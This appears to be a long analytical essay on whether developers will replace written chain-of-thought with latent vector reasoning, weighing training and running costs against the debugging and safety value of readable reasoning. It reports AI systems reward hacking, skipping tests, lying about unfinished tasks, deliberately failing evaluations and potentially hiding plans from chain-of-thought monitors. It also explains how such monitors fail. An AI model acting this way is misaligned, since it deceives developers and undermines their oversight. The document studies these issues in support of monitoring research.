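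Huginn's training figures show how these limits would affect a model that had to process positions in order. Its developers used 4,096 chips, each working on one text of 4,096 tokens, so each update covered about 16.8 million tokens. At the speed they report, an update took around 15 seconds, and all 47,000 updates took about 8 days of computing. If each chip had instead processed its positions one at a time, at 50 milliseconds each, an update would have taken 205 seconds and the run 111 days, with most of each chip idle.

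The developers would have needed to assign each chip 4,096 texts at once to give it as much parallel work as before. Each update would then have covered 69 billion tokens, and their supply of 795 billion would have run out after 12 updates, which is too few for a model to learn much.

Longer texts make the delay worse. At the same 50 milliseconds per position, one update on a text of 131,072 tokens would take 1.8 hours. Looping every layer twice only doubles the minimum time for an update, whatever the length of the text.

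### No library of vector reasoning

Models learn to reason in writing partly from the large number of published textbooks, proofs, forum answers and commented programs that show how one step leads to the next. Nobody has a comparable collection of good reasoning in vectors, and people can't write one.

A developer that switched from written reasoning to vectors would give up a reusable stock of training material. Developers can check written reasoning, edit it and use it to train models of any size, even after they stop using the model that wrote it. A company could also have a capable model generate vector reasoning and save it, but a successor with different weights couldn't use it directly, because a vector has meaning only in relation to the weights that produced and read it.

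Huginn's developers argue nearly the opposite: that latent reasoning has an advantage because it needs no special data, whereas models that write out their reasoning have to train on long demonstrations. Huginn learned to use its loops just by predicting the next token in ordinary text. Their argument is fair for looped models, and the full-bandwidth transformer also learns from ordinary text. However, predicting the next token with a few loops or two steps of feedback teaches a model to use short stretches of hidden computation, but gives it no examples of how to sustain an argument for thousands of steps without words. Demonstrations of written reasoning are also less necessary than they were, because reinforcement learning can improve written reasoning using only problems with checkable answers.

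A shortage of human text could favour latent methods, because they may learn more from the same amount. Huang and colleagues compared feedback models with ordinary models trained for the same number of passes through their text. With 271 million parameters, 100 different tokens per parameter and three passes, the feedback model needed 41% less text to predict as well as the ordinary one. With 778 million parameters, 50 different tokens per parameter and one pass, it needed 20% less. Feedback would therefore suit a company with plenty of chips but little good data, unless it could afford to run a larger ordinary model.

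### Does reinforcement learning remove the penalty?

Those who expect neuralese often point out that reinforcement learning is already sequential, because the model has to write out an attempt at a problem token by token before the software can score it. Adding a vector to each step hardly slows this down. Recurrence does disrupt parallel training, but that makes up a smaller share of a training run as reinforcement learning grows.

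There is little evidence of how large that share has become. Leading developers rarely publish the split, and xAI's hint of an even split for Grok 4 dates from July 2025. For 2026, Raschka mentions reports that OpenAI bought tens of thousands of Mac computers for models to practise on during reinforcement learning. He also cites a remark by Nvidia's chief executive that Astra was training on about 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Both suggest very large training efforts, but neither shows how OpenAI divided its computing power. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* raises but does not answer the question of whether reinforcement learning has grown enough to make recurrent models worthwhile.

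The table shows how the share could affect the length of the whole run, relative to training an ordinary model, if recurrence slows all training except the generation of attempts. The middle column uses the full-bandwidth transformer's slowdown factor of 1.28, and the last uses a factor of 100 to illustrate exact training in order.

| Share of training time spent generating attempts | Other training takes 1.28 times as long | Other training takes 100 times as long |
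|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.28 | 99 |
| 50% | 1.14 | 50.5 |
| 90% | 1.03 | 10.9 |

If the approximation works, the penalty is already modest, and more reinforcement learning makes it smaller. If only exact training works, the run takes 50 times as long even when generation takes up half of it. Neither result depends much on whether the true share today is 30% or 60%, so the growth of post-training is weaker evidence for neuralese than it first appears.

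A company could avoid the extra pre-training compute by adding recurrence afterwards. Wang and colleagues' later training stages covered 18 billion tokens, so processing each token three times instead of once added 36 billion token-passes, or 9% of the 400 billion tokens in their longest pre-training run. But their model had already learned to use feedback before those stages, and they list converting a finished ordinary model as future work. Nanbeige's developers found that converting an existing transformer into a looped model worked less well than training one from scratch.

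Reinforcement learning is only partly sequential. After the model generates its attempts, the software calculates how to change the weights. With an ordinary transformer, it can do this for every token of an attempt in parallel. In a feedback model, each token's probability also depends on the vector before it, and that vector depends on the one before that. If the weights have changed since the model generated the attempt, as often happens in large training systems, the old vectors no longer match what the current model would produce. Recalculating them exactly for an attempt of 10,000 tokens takes 10,000 sequential steps.

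Wang and colleagues propose two shortcuts but have tested neither in reinforcement learning. One is to reuse the old vectors, which biases the result if the model has changed much. The other is to recalculate them with a few parallel runs, as in pre-training. In a related test, they used the second method to rebuild the model's cache for four maths solutions averaging 420 tokens. After three runs, the model's most likely next token was the same with the rebuilt cache as with the original at 99.88% of positions. That is about one mismatch in every two solutions, which seems tolerable, but four short solutions can't show whether the method works on chains of many thousands of tokens.

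The shortcuts also limit what the model can learn. Reusing old vectors removes the gradient between vectors, and three parallel runs let the gradient pass through at most two consecutive feedback steps. Attention still connects distant positions, so the model might learn to store something useful and retrieve it later. But in a chain of 500 vectors, each built on the last, no gradient would pass from the end to the beginning. A model would most plausibly learn to reason at length in vectors during reinforcement learning, but these shortcuts provide little direct training for long chains.

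### What it costs to run

Running costs consist of computation, memory and delay, and a design can reduce one while raising another.

Running a model's whole stack of layers twice doubles the computation for each token. If an ordinary model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, a twice-looped version must solve the same problem in fewer than 5,000 to save computation. Models that loop only part of the stack need a smaller reduction. Inkling 2 Mini's loops raise the parameters used per token from 3.4 to 5.4 billion, so its reasoning would have to shrink by 37% to break even. Ouro runs its stack four times, so its reasoning would have to shrink by more than three quarters to save computation.

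These thresholds exclude the prompt, which the model must also process twice and which doesn't get shorter. The table's figures are passes through the stack, with each token counted once per loop.

| Length of prompt | Ordinary model, 10,000 tokens of reasoning | Two loops, 6,000 tokens | Two loops, 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 12,000 | 8,000 |
| 2,000 tokens | 12,000 | 16,000 | 12,000 |
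| 20,000 tokens | 30,000 | 52,000 | 48,000 |

Once the prompt is longer than the original chain of thought, shortening the chain cannot save enough computation to offset the second loop. Coding agents often read far more than they write, so this is common. Two things reduce the disadvantage. Chips process prompts efficiently because they can handle all the tokens together, and attention computation grows faster than the length of the text, so halving a very long chain saves more than half of its attention computation.

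The full-bandwidth transformer adds almost no work per token, so nearly any shortening of its reasoning chain saves computation. However, Wang and colleagues say their current design doesn't work with multi-token prediction, which speeds up generation by producing several tokens per step. If an ordinary model averaged 1.8 tokens per step with that method, the full-bandwidth transformer would need a chain 44% shorter to finish in the same time. Resuming a saved conversation would also take three or four passes over the text, because the text alone doesn't contain the vectors the model feeds back.

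A looped model needs less memory because it stores fewer weights for the same depth. Nanbeige4.2-3B applies 22 layers twice, so it needs about half as many layer parameters as an ordinary model with 44 layers. This is especially useful on a laptop or phone. In a data centre, one copy of the weights can serve many users at once, so the saving per user is much smaller. Storing fewer weights also reduces traffic between chips during training.

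Each user needs a separate cache, and looping doesn't shrink it. The two passes produce different keys and values, so Nanbeige's cache is as large as a 44-layer model's. Its developers tried sharing one cache between the passes, which halved the cache's size but made the model worse. Huginn's developers limited their model to four loops' worth of cache without lowering its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. Overwriting the cache this way also lengthens the hidden chain, so a company trying to save memory could unintentionally make its model harder to monitor.

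Each additional loop normally makes the user wait longer for every token. According to *How to Loop Your Transformer*, the slowdown is proportional to the number of loops, so a model with two loops has to halve the length of its reasoning to answer as quickly as before. The paper also tests a method that avoids most of this delay by having each loop use the previous loop's result from the preceding token. That result is already available, so all the loops for the current token can run at the same time. The model still does all the extra arithmetic, but the user waits for roughly one loop instead of several.

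### When a switch would pay

A small amount of looping may be worthwhile even if it doesn't shorten the reasoning. *SMELT* (2026), a study by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and elsewhere, runs the middle half of a model's layers twice. To offset the extra computation, the researchers made the vectors narrower, then added parameters elsewhere so that the looped and ordinary models matched in computation per token, total size and cache. In experiments with models of up to 54 billion parameters, the looped models needed 6.8–18.0% less training computation to predict text as well as the ordinary ones. The benefit was largest in coding.

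It is less clear that companies would benefit from many loops. *Parcae* (2026) finds that the best number of loops grows with the training budget, and estimates that a company with ten times as much computation should use about 2.5 times as many loops and 6 times as much text. But this assumes a fixed number of parameters, and a large company can build a bigger model. Loop counts have fallen in larger projects, from an average of 32 in Huginn to four in Ouro and two in Loopie, which has 20 billion parameters. *Parcae* also finds that the benefit of running a trained model with more loops levels off.

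For feedback, a company has to recover the higher training cost by running the model more cheaply. The break-even point is:

reduction in reasoning needed = extra share of training cost × (training cost ÷ lifetime running cost)

If feedback adds 28% to the cost of training, and running the model over its lifetime costs as much as training it without feedback, the reasoning has to become 28% shorter to recover the added cost. If running the model costs four times as much as training it, 7% is enough. Both figures assume that written reasoning accounts for most of the running cost and that the company would not otherwise train the ordinary model for longer.

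A company could also spend the extra 28% on a larger ordinary model, which might also use fewer tokens. Raschka notes that OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol at similar performance. Feedback's remaining advantage would be a lower cost per token than the larger model's.

Replacing text altogether would be harder. The parallel approximation would need to work without tokens to stabilize it, and reinforcement learning would have to teach the model to use chains far longer than gradients can be propagated through. The resulting model would also need to be good enough to justify giving up written reasoning as training data. A company might accept a large increase in training costs for a model that could solve problems no ordinary model could, but if the only benefit were shorter answers, it could get much of the saving by adding feedback and keeping the text.

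## What developers and customers gain from readable reasoning

A developer that gave up written reasoning would also lose a way to find out why its models fail. Estimates of computing costs leave out this loss, but it affects how quickly the developer can improve its next model.

### Finding faults in training

During reinforcement learning, a model can earn a high score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model that has to make a program pass its tests might instead set the testing software to skip them all.

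OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes using GPT-4o to read a newer model's chain of thought during training. The newer model discovered two hacks that worked in nearly all its training environments (the practice tasks and the software that scores them). After noticing each hack, the team fixed the bugs that allowed it, and the hacking rate fell sharply.

GPT-4o caught far more of another model's hacks when it could read that model's reasoning as well as its actions. The model often wrote "Let's hack" before cheating, whereas a reader with only the code has to work out what thousands of lines do. Reading the reasoning can also reveal dangerous intentions, but even a developer that cared only about performance would want to do it, because every hack left in place wastes computing power teaching the model to cheat. OpenAI says it also reads the reasoning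 of the agents it uses internally, to catch reward hacking and other misbehaviour.

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's tests and training, gives a more detailed case. While working on a geometry problem during training, the model reached the equation −½S = −12, where S is the area of a triangle. It correctly worked out that S was 24 but kept writing 48, which it first called an accident and then blamed on a demon. At the end it derived 24 again but gave 48 as its final answer.

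Anthropic explains that the answer key was wrong. The area was 24, but the key listed 48, so the model had earned a higher reward for the wrong answer. Anthropic calls this back-and-forth "answer thrashing" and often saw it on problems with incorrect keys.

If the model had given only its answer, the scoring software would have counted 48 as correct because it matched the key. A person who checked the geometry would have found the mistake, but might have concluded that the model couldn't solve a simple equation and needed more algebra practice. The reasoning showed that the model could solve the equation, which pointed to a fault in the training data.

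The model's own explanations for the problem, an accident and a demon, were both wrong. Anthropic confirmed the real cause by tracing the answer back through the network, and found that a feature promoting "48" was already active while the model was reading the question. Researchers could use the same tools on a model that reasons in vectors, but they would first need a reason to suspect this problem, which in this case was the visible contradiction.

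### Repairing prompts

Customers also read reasoning to find out what is wrong with their instructions. In May 2025, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro's raw reasoning with summaries in AI Studio, its website for developers. In *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user complained that they used to find flaws in their work by reading the raw reasoning, and that the final answer left these flaws out. With only a summary, the user could no longer correct the model's wrong assumptions. Google staff in the thread accepted that the summaries weren't detailed enough for debugging prompts.

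Another programmer found that OpenAI's o3-mini kept failing at one seemingly easy part of a task. They couldn't see its reasoning, so they tried Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which displayed its own. Claude could do that part only when it had room to write enough text. The programmer inferred from the number of reasoning tokens OpenAI reported that o3-mini hadn't been writing enough. They stayed with Claude because it was easier to write effective prompts for, although it didn't seem smarter to them.

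These accounts come from people who cared enough to write about the subject, so they can't show how many customers work this way.

### Reusing the text

Written reasoning is also good material for *distillation*, which means training one model on another's output. According to *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026), two smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 learned to reason from about 800,000 examples written by DeepSeek-R1, with no reinforcement learning of their own. DeepSeek had tried to make R1's reasoning readable after an earlier version mixed languages and was hard to follow. *LLM Readability as a Tool* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) quotes the company's explanation that it wanted to share more readable reasoning with the open community.

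Reasoning text may not have to make sense to be useful for training. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, points to experiments in which models learned as well from false reasoning with correct results as from carefully chosen reasoning, according to VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*. If so, distillation gives developers a reason to keep reasoning in tokens that other models can process, but a weaker reason to keep it in clear English.

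A misuse filter needs to recognise what the text means. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for programmers, says the company may encrypt parts of Claude's reasoning for safety reasons before sending a response. A filter that reads English can work on many models, while one that reads vectors would need separate training for each. Filters could still check a latent-reasoning model's answers and actions, so the developer would lose only part of this protection.

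Models can also continue each other's written reasoning. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) tested this on 100 medical calculations in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* They removed any stated answer from one model's reasoning and gave the rest to other models as though it were their own. Agreement between the models' answers rose from 25% to as much as 66%, although the models sometimes agreed on a wrong answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of the five models.

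| Who wrote the reasoning | OpenThinker-7B answers | GPT-OSS-20B answers | QwQ-32B answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 18 | 45 | 36 |
| The answering model | 24 | 43 | 38 |
| Nemotron, a 1.5-billion-parameter model | 15 | 24 | 30 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 44 | 43 | 40 |
| QwQ-32B | 37 | 39 | 38 |

When OpenThinker was given GPT-OSS's reasoning, it did about as well as GPT-OSS itself. OpenThinker may have had little left to work out, as with a calculation that is missing only its last line. Bad reasoning passed between models just as easily, and GPT-OSS's score fell by nearly half when it was given Nemotron's reasoning.

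The reasoning that helped other models wasn't always the clearest to people. Two models in the study, GPT-OSS and DAPO-Qwen-32B, produced reasoning that was about equally useful to other models, but fifteen computer science and healthcare researchers rated GPT-OSS's steps as less clear.

Anthropic's customers can already use this kind of exchange on some platforms. If they switch from Claude Sonnet 5.5 to the stronger Opus 5.5 partway through a conversation, Opus can read Sonnet's earlier reasoning. Anthropic blocks many other combinations, partly to keep weaker models with fewer safeguards from reading the reasoning of advanced ones.

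A developer could try to train a translator between two models' vectors, but it would need a new one whenever it replaced either model. Copies of a single model wouldn't need a translator, so a company running thousands of identical agents, like OpenBrain in *AI 2027*, would lose little by giving up text for communication between them.

### What customers can actually see

Leading companies now withhold most of their models' reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, but the Claude 4 models returned summaries, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026). Newer Claude models return no reasoning text by default, and customers who ask for it get a summary written by a different model. Customers still pay for every token of the full reasoning. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning of the models it runs for customers, though its *How to handle the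 raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to display the reasoning of a model that people can download and run themselves.

This is strong evidence that customer demand alone won't keep reasoning readable. When Google's users protested, product lead Logan Kilpatrick replied in the *Massive Regression* thread that raw reasoning was clearly valuable to developers, but that very few people read it in the Gemini app. He could imagine raw reasoning becoming a critical requirement as models did more before answering. One user said that DeepSeek R1, which still showed its reasoning, was now more valuable to them than Gemini. If many large customers had felt that way, the other companies would have had a strong incentive to show their models' reasoning.

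Developers keep reasoning text secret partly because it is so useful to competitors. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that rivals use thousands of fake accounts to collect Claude's reasoning and train their own models on it. Anthropic encrypts the reasoning, but users found they could get Claude to print it by editing earlier parts of a conversation. Anthropic's newest models reject such edits from all customers, and several others reject them from accounts created since 31 August 2026.

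Vectors would protect a model's reasoning from copying more thoroughly than encryption, because they would be of little use to a model with different weights. This gives companies a commercial reason to adopt neuralese, though probably a minor one, since they can already hide the reasoning text and rivals can train on a model's answers either way.

Developers can still read the reasoning they hide from customers. OpenAI could find and fix its two reward hacks without showing customers anything, and Anthropic found the incorrect answer key during training, before the model had any customers. The case for keeping reasoning in text therefore depends mainly on how useful it is to the developer.

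### Explanations written afterwards

A model that reasoned in vectors could still write an explanation afterwards, and for some purposes that would be enough. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) gives the example of a right triangle with shorter sides of 5 and 12 cm. The model writes out how Pythagoras's theorem gives a third side of 13 cm, and so a perimeter of 30 cm. A person can check those steps whether or not the model used them to find the answer.

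An explanation may also give readers much of what they now get from a chain of thought. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) tested whether a model's reasoning helps a judge predict answers. Reasoning from a Llama model improved predictions of that model's own answers by 24.0 percentage points, and predictions of other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. About three quarters of the benefit therefore came from information about the problem or hints about the answer, and had little to do with how that particular model worked.

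Readable reasoning helps developers debug a model. Because a model can build on the steps in its chain of thought, researchers can change a step and see whether the answer changes. A latent-reasoning model has already computed its answer when it starts its explanation, so changing the explanation can't affect the answer.

Training the model to explain itself honestly would also be difficult. A developer could reward explanations that sound convincing or reach the right answer, but would have no readable record of the actual reasoning to compare them with. Kambhampati compares explanations written afterwards to the way a teacher presents a solution found after many false starts, choosing whatever presentation helps the class understand it. To find out why the teacher got stuck, someone would need to see the false starts.

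Suppose the model in Anthropic's geometry case had reasoned in vectors, answered 48 and then explained the answer. If it had learned to write explanations that supported its answers, it might have produced neat but faulty algebra ending in 48. The useful clue, a mismatch between the working and the answer, would have disappeared.

The same case shows that text written before an answer doesn't necessarily show how the model reached it. The model had probably memorised 48 and would have given that answer whatever its algebra showed. When a model can recall an answer or work it out in one forward pass, its chain of thought may be little more than an explanation written in advance. The text is a better guide to the model's reasoning on long problems, which the model can't solve without it.

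A summary of hidden reasoning text may leave out something important, but the developer can check it against the original, whereas latent reasoning would leave no original text to read.

### How much better would a latent model have to be?

The programmer who gave up on o3-mini got more work done with a model whose reasoning was visible, even though nothing suggested that model was more intelligent. Readable reasoning made the model more capable for that user. Benchmarks don't measure this gain because nobody corrects the prompt partway through a test.

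A simple calculation shows how this could offset a better benchmark score. Suppose users can fix a third of a text-reasoning model's failures by reading its reasoning, but only a tenth of a latent model's failures by trial and error. These shares are invented for illustration. Two thirds of the first model's failures remain, compared with nine tenths of the second's, so the latent model breaks even when:

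reduction in failures needed = 1 − (2/3 ÷ 9/10) = 26%

For comparison, the full-bandwidth transformer's gains on maths and coding benchmarks amount to about 7% fewer failures.

The break-even point would fall if users became less able to help. Most customers of the leading companies already can't see the raw reasoning, and people might have few useful corrections for a model far more capable than they are. A latent model might also solve problems that a text-reasoning model couldn't, however much users fixed their prompts. Developers would then have a strong reason to give up readable reasoning, especially if a competitor was about to release such a model. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include major AI developers, warns that technical and commercial pressures could end readable reasoning.

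A company could reduce the loss by keeping a text-reasoning model to check its training tasks for wrong answer keys and faulty scoring software before the latent model trains on them. However, a weaker model might miss hacks that a stronger one would find. According to *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI's paper on the experiment, the model that found the two hacks was the company's most advanced at the time.

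## The safety value of readable reasoning, and whether it will last

AI safety researchers want to keep reasoning readable mainly because it might reveal that a model is planning something harmful. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) makes the best-known case for this. Its 41 authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as Kokotajlo, Roger and Irving. The paper calls this opportunity to spot harmful plans fragile because it depends on how companies currently build and train their models.

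### Why hard tasks may force a model to think out loud

A transformer can carry out a long chain of consecutive steps only by writing down intermediate results, so it has to do part of its reasoning in text when a task is hard enough. The worst things an AI might do, such as carrying out a sophisticated cyberattack or secretly copying its own weights to another computer, probably take so much planning that some of it would have to appear in the text, where a monitor might notice it.

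This argument combines the claim that models' architecture requires them to use text for sufficiently difficult tasks with the claim that their training makes the text understandable to people by default. The architecture guarantees only that the tokens contain information the model needs. People can usually understand the text because pre-training on human writing gives models a strong tendency to use words in their ordinary senses.

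Models also write down things they don't need to, such as an intention to cheat on an easy task. Korbak and colleagues consider this tendency useful but unreliable, because training could remove it and a model that detected monitoring might suppress it. They can't say how much of monitoring's success so far depends on this tendency and how much on models needing to write out their reasoning. The difference matters for designs like the full-bandwidth transformer, which keep the text but add a second channel, because such a model might still write out its plans but wouldn't have to.

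Training that rewards only the final answer puts little pressure on a model to make its reasoning look innocent. But when users asked older chatbots to "think step by step," the reasoning was part of the answer, so it came under the same training pressure as the rest of the answer to look helpful and harmless.

Monitoring can prevent serious harm only if the harmful act requires long reasoning, the incriminating part of that reasoning appears in the text, and the monitor recognises it. The second condition seems least likely to hold. Suppose a model writes a large program and hides a security hole in it. It needs thousands of tokens to design the program, but it might choose where to put the hole in a single pass and so write only about legitimate design. Korbak and colleagues accept that reasoning can look harmless in this way. They also point out that some dangerous acts need hardly any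 reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes work.

The argument works better for long plots, where a model has to keep track of what it has hidden and from whom. If a monitor had an independent 10% chance of noticing each of 50 incriminating steps, it would have a 99.5% chance of noticing at least one. But the chances aren't independent if the model has learned to disguise its reasoning consistently, so the value of monitoring depends heavily on whether training teaches models to do this.

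### How OpenAI measures monitorability

*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, describes OpenAI's attempt to track how informative its models' reasoning is. OpenAI's December 2025 summary, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, lists 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In each, a monitor (usually GPT-5 Thinking) reads some of what another model produced and tries to predict a particular fact about that model's behaviour. The reasoning doesn't have to be complete. A model multiplying long numbers may skip writing 2 × 2 = 4, for example, and the monitor can still follow without that step.

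The researchers score the monitor as follows:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is how often the monitor flags cases with the behaviour, and the true negative rate is how often it clears cases without it. A monitor that flags 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Random guessing scores 0.25, and flagging everything scores 0. Unlike some common measures, this score doesn't change merely because one model cheats more often than another.

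To calculate the score, researchers have to know what the model really did. In *intervention* tests, they add something to the prompt, such as a hint that a professor thinks the answer is D, and ask the monitor whether the addition influenced the model. Suppose a model picks D 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint must have caused at least 60 of every 85 D answers the model gives with it, so the monitor gets the maximum sensitivity score if it flags 71% of those D answers.

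That standard can give a monitor too much credit. In Guan and colleagues' example, the model follows the hint on 80 of every 100 questions and guesses on the rest, so the hint caused 80 of the 85 hinted answers. A monitor could miss a quarter of those 80 and still get a perfect score. The problem disappears if the model never gives the hinted answer without the hint, and the researchers recommend choosing tasks where it rarely does.

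*Process* tests use maths and physics problems that have only a few known solution methods. One asks for the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, that travels 1,000 metres before it decays. Experts listed three valid methods, and when the model gets the answer right, the monitor has to find evidence that it used at least one of them. *Outcome-property* tests use behaviour that researchers can establish independently. For example, if a coding task is impossible but the model's program passes every test, the model must have tampered with the tests.

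### What monitors lose without the text

Monitors that read only the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and final answers. Guan and colleagues treat the second group's score as a baseline for how well monitoring would work if developers switched to neuralese. The baseline is rough because developers could also study a neuralese model's vectors, but the comparison is the most direct evidence that readable reasoning has safety value.

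The failures fit the argument about hard tasks. In most tests of misbehaviour, the only misses the researchers found seemed to come from incorrect labels. The exception was a set of tasks that the model couldn't complete because its tools failed or vital information was missing. The model sometimes lied about having finished, and its reasoning didn't reveal the lie. Such a lie takes no planning, so the model doesn't need to write about it. OpenAI also found very low monitorability in a test of whether models side with users who ask them to judge a personal dispute.

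Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. OpenAI trained a family of models across a hundredfold range of pre-training compute and compared them at similar levels of ability. A developer could make monitoring easier by running a smaller model that reasons for longer instead of a large model that reasons little. This would take more computing power and might slightly reduce ability, a tradeoff OpenAI calls the *monitorability tax*. OpenAI trained each model only once, and one size didn't fit the trend.

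The link between the length of written reasoning and how well it can be monitored suggests that looped layers and vector feedback could make monitoring harder, because both can shorten that reasoning. A company that adopted them to save money could leave its monitors with less to read, even if its chains of thought stayed in clear English.

Readable reasoning may also make it easier for weak models to supervise strong ones. Letting a monitor think for longer improved its predictions, and the improvement was greater when it could read the chain of thought. Asking the supervised model follow-up questions, such as whether it had done something "sketchy", also helped, but less so when the monitor could see only the model's reply and not the reasoning behind it. A neuralese model could answer follow-up questions, but it wouldn't produce readable reasoning to go with its answers.

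Guan and colleagues' comparisons between companies' models are less reliable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the least monitorable reasoning of the models they tested, but all the monitors were OpenAI models, which may be better at monitoring each other's reasoning.

### Is training eroding the value of text?

Reinforcement learning favours whatever text helps a model reach the right answer. Guan and colleagues tracked monitorability through two large training runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. In both, average monitorability rose early and then stayed roughly level, apart from a considerable dip midway through the Codex run. The changes mostly followed the length of the reasoning. *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, a 2026 paper that uses the same metric, has an optimistic title.

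One apparent decline was a statistical error. As o3's training went on, monitors seemed to get worse at noticing when it deliberately failed tests of dangerous knowledge. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, explain that the model had largely stopped failing on purpose. They had sampled 30 answers to each question with an incentive to fail and 30 without. Even if the incentive had no effect, the measured failure rate would be higher with it on about half the questions by chance, and the original method kept those questions in the score.

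The corrected method uses 60% of the answers to choose questions with a convincing effect and the rest to calculate the score. From about step 600 of training, fewer than 10% of questions qualified, so there was too little misbehaviour to measure. As models become better behaved, it will get harder to find out whether monitors would catch them misbehaving.

### Compressed and unfamiliar wording

If a company penalises long reasoning, or a model must fit its work into limited space, training may favour a private language denser than English. Researchers have already published chains of thought with odd grammar and out-of-place tokens. Guan and colleagues argue that their tests account for this automatically, because the monitor's score should fall if strange wording hides something relevant.

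That holds for the monitor in the test, but a person still might not understand the reasoning. The researchers give the example that accurate reasoning in French is useless to a monitor that doesn't know French. One OpenAI model might have learned the same "French" as another. People would then have to trust a monitor's translation, as the researchers in *AI 2027* have to trust Agent-3.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes an easier check, in which a language model rates how legible the reasoning is and how much of the necessary reasoning it covers. This could give early warning if either declines, but it doesn't establish how well an AI can follow reasoning that people can't. Regular tests with human readers would settle that more directly.

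OpenAI also deliberately made reasoning harder to monitor to check whether its tests would detect the change. In one run, the researchers rewarded a model about the size of o4-mini for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. Monitorability fell sharply, mainly because the model wrote much less. Later in training, some chains of thought were single filler words such as "Weasel". In another run, they penalised any mention of three topics, including reward hacking, and only one of the 13 evaluations showed a drop in monitorability. Such narrow training pressure may therefore do limited damage, but a company with only a few tests could easily miss it.

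If a model's written reasoning became unreadable, its developer would lose less by switching to neuralese, because staff could no longer check the reasoning by reading it.

### Training answers can change the reasoning

A company can also damage the chain of thought without scoring it. Suppose training penalises answers in which a model admits to skipping a test. Each update makes such admissions less likely, and some of the effect can carry over to the reasoning because the same weights produce both, even if the reasoning itself is not scored. Guan and colleagues cite evidence that this sometimes happens. OpenAI also describes how a model can learn to avoid lines of thought that tend to end in low-scoring answers.

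Using the reasoning to fix problems can also create pressure, because when developers read about a hack and remove the fault that allowed it, the hacks that survive tend to be those the model didn't mention. Korbak and colleagues compare this to evolutionary pressure across training runs. This is a drawback of the debugging that makes readable reasoning commercially useful, though leaving known faults in place would be worse for most developers.

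Companies have to train their models' answers, so a promise not to train the chain of thought gives only partial protection. A company might also choose to train the chain of thought directly. Korbak and colleagues think some direct supervision of reasoning could plausibly make models much safer, which might justify a small loss of monitorability.

### Can models control what they write?

A capable model might hide its reasoning on purpose. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tests a simpler skill, whether models can follow instructions about their chain of thought, such as to avoid certain words or use only lower-case letters. On more than 13,000 tasks, 13 models succeeded between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Many noticed that they were breaking the instruction but continued anyway. Telling models they were being monitored raised their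 success rates slightly, while longer reasoning lowered them. One small open model became more than ten times worse at the task during reinforcement learning.

Writing in lower case is very different from concealing a plan, and the two abilities aren't consistently related. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared scores for control and monitorability across 12 models and found that the correlation depended on which instruction and which monitoring test the researchers used. A low control score is therefore at most mildly reassuring.

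The earlier results also don't necessarily apply to newer models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at controlling its chain of thought.

### What a model can do without writing

Written reasoning also loses safety value when models get better at reasoning within a single forward pass, because they then need to write out their reasoning for fewer dangerous tasks. Researchers can track this by measuring models' time horizons without a chain of thought, as Thinking Machines did for Inkling.

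*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) cites work showing that these silent time horizons are growing in ordinary leading models. It also cites studies finding that such models increasingly combine several facts in one pass, and that filler tokens improve their maths when they can't write out their working. Filler tokens provide more parallel computation but don't lengthen the chain of consecutive steps, so they are less worrying than vectors passed from one step to the next.

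The growth rate of models' ability to reason silently matters as much as its current level. Suppose, using invented figures, that the best models could silently do tasks that take a person 5 minutes, while a dangerous plot required as much thought as an 8-hour task. The length of the tasks they could do silently would have to double 6.6 times to close the gap. That would take more than six years at one doubling a year, but just over two years at one every four months.

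The safety case for text could therefore weaken even if the architecture stays the same, leaving no change for anyone to announce or object to. The technical case for neuralese might also weaken, because a model that can do more in one pass has less need to carry unfinished reasoning into the next.

### Reading DiffusionGemma's drafts

If people could read vectors well enough, a developer could stop using text for reasoning and still oversee it. Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a limited version of this idea on DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model adapted from a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model. The model starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times. Each revision receives the tokens from the previous draft and, for every position, a vector that blends token embeddings as Soft Thinking does.

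Google DeepMind calculates that the model's opaque serial depth is up to 608,016, or 28.6 times that of the matching Gemma 4 model, if nobody can read what passes between drafts. If people can read it, the depth falls to 23,571, or 1.1 times the Gemma 4 model's. The higher figure is about three times what the model normally reaches, because it usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions.

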